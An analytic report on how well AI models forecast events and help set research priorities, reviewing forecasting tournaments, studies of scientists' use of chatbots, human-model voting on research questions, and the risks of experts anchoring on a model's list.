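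The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with human forecasts that have not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

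Market questions have a different weakness, because forecasters are shown the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore get an excellent score by copying the price, without any judgement of its own.

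Parity is still the most likely conclusion, because a tournament without these problems also supports it. On the platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

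Models' forecasting skill varies by subject. They do little better than chance at predicting which research directions will grow. Forecasts about AI also have a bad record, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this among a long series of underestimates.

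### From forecasts to decisions

A ministry mostly needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, from causal forecasts, which describe the difference an action makes. For example, if the ministry restricts water use next summer, reservoirs will probably be low that autumn, because ministries restrict water in dry years. This conditional forecast is correct, but anyone who read it as causal would wrongly conclude that restrictions lower reservoir levels.

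Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test from about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. Causal forecasts are even harder to check, since nobody can observe the same summer with and without restrictions. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing models on a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

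Good forecasts may also fail to improve decisions if people use models mainly to collect arguments. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment with 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two start-ups, listed pros and cons, and chose the one they thought would be more successful. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had a time limit.

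| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit: right choice | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit: right choice | 54% | 65% |

Without a time limit, the chatbot more than doubled the number of categories of considerations on people's lists, from 4.1 to 9.4 out of a possible 20, but it did not significantly improve their choices. People with the chatbot also felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of their lists.

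These results do not rule out a useful benefit. Across the two rows combined, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 18 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that everyone judged the same two start-ups, a filter bottle that succeeded and a charging device that failed. With another pair, the same extra arguments might have helped a lot or pushed people towards the wrong answer.

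The experiment does not contradict the Kickstarter tournament, because its chatbot was instructed to supply pros and cons from the videos rather than a forecast. The study did not test whether people would have chosen better with a forecast from the model. A ministry would probably benefit less from a longer list of considerations than from an estimate of which ones matter.

### Questions that nobody has asked

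In all of these tests, someone else chose the questions, and each answer had to be a probability or a choice between two options. A forecasting score is an average over those questions, so developments not covered by them don't affect it. A system could score perfectly on ForecastBench without ever raising an issue its users had not thought of.

The conservation scanners' warning about plastic cable from fibre-optic drones shows how finding a question differs from forecasting its answer. Once someone has noticed the cable, a good forecaster can estimate how many kilometres of it will litter a region by 2030. The hard part was connecting a new weapon with entangled animals when no database or prediction market had a question about it. Forecasters also treat finding questions as separate work. The Forecasting Research Institute spent part of 2022 and 2023 interviewing 24 people to develop a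 method for generating useful questions about risks from AI.

Scoring rules also give little reward for attention to unlikely events. If an event's true probability is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the error adds

$$(p - q)^2$$

to the expected Brier score. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a new industry will double a region's demand for water. A forecaster who ignores the possibility and says 0% loses only 0.0009 on average. Saying 50% for an event with a true probability of 60% costs 0.01, about 11 times as much. The first mistake could matter far more to the ministry, but a developer who wants a high score has much more reason to fix the second.

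Cheap forecasts partly make up for this. A ministry that could once afford expert forecasts on ten questions can now get model forecasts on thousands, including many about events that seemed too unlikely to justify paying experts. It could also have a model write the questions, though a model trained on published text will probably start with what people already discuss. Cassi AI's system generates some questions when it breaks a forecast into parts, but it starts from a question someone has given it.

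## What happens when people and models set agendas together?

Scientists already use models to develop research ideas, but they usually supply the question or the idea themselves. In one small test, researchers who worked with models wrote higher-rated proposals than those who worked alone. A second study, the only one of the two that comes close to setting an agenda, had people and models choose a list of important questions together. The people and models agreed more about past breakthroughs than about future questions.

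### How scientists use models to find questions

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million research messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor. The scientists belonged to a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI is expanding to as many as 200,000 people, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the results.

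A Chinese news report on the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), says 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas. It also gives a breakdown of those messages.

| What the scientist wanted | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Help with a specific question that the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Improvements to an existing idea | 36% |
| Suggestions for research questions | 23% |
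| Unclear | 6% |

These averages combine exploring research directions with developing specific questions. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask models for suggestions when exploring, but when developing a specific question, they usually supply it themselves and have the model refine or evaluate it. Models may therefore have the most influence at the start of a project, when one suggestion can affect all the later work.

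Counting messages may understate this influence. A scientist could get a question from the model in one message and spend the next 20 refining it. But a scientist who asks for a question may not adopt it. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. Software labeled the messages without anyone reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the labels by hand.

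Finding ideas appears to be a small part of how scientists use models. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary (박, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*), researchers rated generating ideas among their most important tasks but seldom used Claude for it. Data analysis and writing made up about two-thirds of the sessions in the ordinary Claude apps. This is compatible with OpenAI's 68%, because most scientists could send a few messages about ideas and hundreds about other things.

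The METR review that Kanke cites found no evidence that four AI companies had handed over their research agendas to models, although such companies might be expected to do so first because they have the strongest models and the most experience with them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) likewise states that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced, but that share is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment can take thousands of lines. Agents can also influence priorities that people formally set, for example when a researcher picks one of five directions that an agent suggested.

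### From 600 candidates to ten

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people and models jointly choose the top ten scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top ten questions for 2026 across AI, physics, chemistry, biology and economics. For each field, software found keywords that were popular or rising in the literature, and two research agents searched the web for background. Six models, three American and three Chinese, then each proposed 100 breakthroughs and 100 questions for that field. Three rounds of voting cut each list of 600 to ten, and the top two from each field went into the final lists.

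| Round | Voters | People's share of the voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 100 | Six models | 0% |
| 100 to 30 | 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents | 30% |
| 30 to 10 | 10 professors, with 7 points per vote, and 30 AI agents, with 1 point | 70% |

People had most of the power only in the last round, after 95% of the candidate questions had been eliminated. They also could not add a question that all six models had missed.

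The 70 agents in the second round had different specialities and backgrounds, but all of them ran on GPT-5. If the votes of $n$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With 70 agents and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that is only about two. The graduate students' votes are probably correlated too, but much less so, which makes it hard to justify giving each agent the same weight as a person.

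Zhao and colleagues compared people's votes with the agents' in the field of AI. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups divide their votes among the candidates in the same proportions. If candidate $i$ gets a share $p_i$ of the people's votes and $q_i$ of the agents', and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

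In the last round, the distance between the professors and agents was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. With only ten professors casting ten votes each, chance could produce a distance of about 0.2 between groups with identical preferences. So the professors and agents agreed on breakthroughs about as closely as this test could detect, while their disagreement about questions was probably real.

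The professors and the GPT-5 agents gave the most votes to the same breakthrough, a demonstration that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It had been widely discussed, so they may have agreed only because they had been exposed to similar material. A question about how to build evaluation standards that reflect real-world reliability got seven votes from the professors and none from the agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people put more emphasis on practical infrastructure and models put more on theoretical capabilities, but one question is weak evidence for that. The question was very likely kept only because professors' votes counted for more. Its seven votes were worth 49 points, compared with an average of 33 per candidate. If all votes had counted equally, it would have had 7 votes against an average of 13.

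The distance for breakthroughs was much larger in the second round (0.394), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents simulating professors match people better than agents simulating graduate students. However, the human voters, the voting rules and the list of candidates also changed between rounds, so the simulated expertise may have had little to do with the increase.

The winning questions in AI were how systems can keep learning in a changing environment and how to make their reasoning verifiable. Both are sensible and already well known, as one would expect from a method that starts with popular keywords. The study had no list made by professors alone for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the models improved the choice of questions.

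### Researchers with and without a model

The clearest comparison of people, models and the two together covers individual research ideas in eye medicine. *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three researchers working alone, three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and researchers who used a model of their choice. In the first two tasks, each participant proposed five ideas, based on a topic or a published paper. In the third, three participants discussed a topic and proposed five ideas as a group. Fifteen eye specialists scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

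| Task | Researchers alone | Models alone | Researchers with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas on a given topic | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Ideas based on a paper | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Group discussion of a topic | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| All ideas | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

Researchers with a model scored one point higher overall than researchers alone (p < 0.0001). Despite the low p-value, the evidence is limited, because with only three people, one unusually weak researcher could account for much of the gap. The researchers with a model also revised their first ideas, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt or from better writing. Nobody carried out the ideas, and in the execution study by Si and colleagues, model-written ideas became much less appealing once they were carried out.

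The model made no difference in group discussions, the setting most relevant to expert panels. Researchers without a model scored 4.5 when they worked on a topic individually and 6.6 when they discussed one in a group, a larger gain than the model gave individuals. Each group produced only five ideas, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can partly substitute for a good colleague. If so, it would help an isolated researcher more than a panel whose members already criticise each other's ideas.

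Models also reduced variety in this study. Given the same paper on an AI system for diabetes care, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both suggested studying the system's cost-effectiveness and its use in different types of diabetes.

### Why a priority list needs consent

Even excellent priorities are of little use if the people who would have to carry them out ignore them. Garry and colleagues argue that priority setting has to produce a good ranking that a funder can also explain, for instance to a manager who asks at the end of the year why some themes got money and others did not.

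After a conventional exercise, the funder can explain its priorities by describing who took part, what they proposed and how their scores produced the order. It can't do this for a model's list, because no rule determines whose views count and the model selects and ranks the priorities in one step that nobody can inspect. Garry and colleagues compare trusting such a list to predicting that the sun will rise without understanding the solar system, since the prediction may be right but comes without an explanation.

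Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *Can AI tools identify crucial health-related research questions?*, also argue that people who take part in a priority-setting exercise are more likely to support its conclusions, while a list of unclear origin may alienate them. They think this danger is greatest in fields where few experts have been involved in setting priorities before, which are also the fields that would gain most from a cheap list. They are less worried about AI-only lists in fields where several expert exercises have taken place recently, but a new list also adds the least there.

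Garry and colleagues offer little evidence that participation changes what people do afterwards. The funders the WHO invited to Geneva had little interest in some of the top priorities, although a transparent process had produced them. Bao and colleagues did find some resistance to models' suggestions. Senior scientists were slightly less willing than junior ones to adopt models' hypotheses, even though they did not rate the hypotheses' quality lower. Senior scientists often sit on panels and lead the teams that would do the work.

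The main reply is that expert panels often fail these tests too. Garry and colleagues cite a review of exercises in eight countries that found little genuine engagement, uneven documentation and no way to appeal the results. A frequent complaint is that the most powerful person in the room has too much influence. Exercises are also slow and expensive, and response rates from poorer countries tend to be low. A model can draw on text from far more people than any panel could include, and can produce separate lists for practitioners, patients or low-income countries in minutes. Garry and colleagues ask whether using a model could be more democratic than surveying experts.

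Using a model could make a list better informed, but it is a poor substitute for asking people. Someone whose article is in the training data has not agreed to the model's ranking and can't object to it. People with no presence online are missing from the data, and many of them are also the hardest for panels to reach. Models could probably do more for participation by translating invitations and summarising long written answers, which would let a team consult thousands of people instead of dozens.

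Garry and colleagues want researchers to report which sources a tool relied on and which criteria it used to rank the priorities. But a model can write a convincing account of its criteria that does not describe how it produced the list. A better record would include the exact prompts, the documents supplied, every list the model returned and each change people made.

### Anchoring on the model's list

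Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An expert who reads a model's ten priorities before writing their own may propose variations on them and forget a problem they see every week at work. Anchoring is more dangerous for a panel than for one person, because a panel's accuracy depends on its members making different mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Take the earlier example of 45 independent experts who are each right 62% of the time, and whose majority picks the better of two proposals about 95% of the time. Now suppose that they first see a model's choice, which is right 60% of the time, and that each expert has a 30% chance of simply following it. If the model is right, the majority is almost always right too. If the model is wrong, each expert's chance of being right falls to 0.7 × 62% = 43%, and the majority's to about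 19%. Overall, the panel is right

$$0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 19\% \approx 68\%$$

of the time. So even if most of the experts ignore the model, the panel loses most of its advantage over it. (The 30% is invented, and real experts would probably follow the model more often when its choice looked sensible.)

Neither joint study measured anchoring. The researchers in the study by Yang and colleagues sensibly wrote their own ideas before they used a model, so the results don't show how a model's list affects people who start from it. The voters in the study by Zhao and colleagues saw only candidates that models had proposed. Organizers could measure the effect with almost no extra effort by showing the model's list to a random half of the experts before they submit ideas and to the other half afterwards. If the ideas from the half who saw the list first are much closer to it, those experts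 are anchoring on it.

### Dividing the work

There are three main ways to divide the work, and no study has compared them.

| Division of labour | Best evidence | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model proposes and people choose | Zhao and colleagues' joint lists | Cheap to generate, expensive to check | People never see what the model left out |
| People propose and a model checks | Yang and colleagues' ratings of single ideas | The usual cost of an expert exercise, plus a little | The model steers people away from unusual ideas |
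| Both propose and a blind panel scores | Blind reviews of single ideas | About twice as much scoring | The panel overrates persuasive proposals |

Having a model propose research directions works best when experts can redirect it, and in two such projects people contributed much of the judgement about what mattered. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (sjastrzebski) describes a chemistry project in which GPT-5.4 generated and ranked proposals for improving a reaction used in manufacturing. Chemists reviewed a shortlist after each of three phases and gave the model new instructions. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes having Claude look for uses of a calculation toolkit in other sciences. He reports that the connections it found were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work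 towards questions their fields cared about.

The drawbacks of this approach come later, when people must test, check and choose among the ideas. *AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. A funder that already rejects most applications gains little from another thousand proposals. Experts who choose from a long list may also favour ideas that resemble their own work, as Bao and colleagues found.

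Having people propose ideas first protects their independence and makes it easier to win their consent. The model can then look for earlier studies, merge duplicates and point out missing populations or treatments. Zyskind found that models often make new questions sound largely answered, so the model's claims about earlier work still need checking. Otherwise, an expert may withdraw the most original idea on the list.

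Blind scoring of a mixed list gives the fairest comparison between ideas from people and models, but it is the most work for the panel. In an average CHNRI exercise with 86 ideas and five criteria, each scorer gives up to 430 answers. Adding as many ideas from a model would raise that to 860, and busy experts might give up or stop reading carefully. Garry and colleagues propose a smaller test in which experts rate ten model-written priorities without knowing where they came from. Hiding the source is reasonable in an experiment, but in an exercise that decides real funding, it would be better to tell participants in advance that some items come from a model, without saying which. If they discovered it later, they could lose trust in the funder.

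Combining these approaches is probably best for most exercises. Experts would submit their ideas privately, and a model would then add a small, fixed number of ideas on topics they had missed. Each expert would score the whole list alone, without seeing the model's scores. If the model added ten ideas to the experts' 86, each expert would have only 50 more answers to give.
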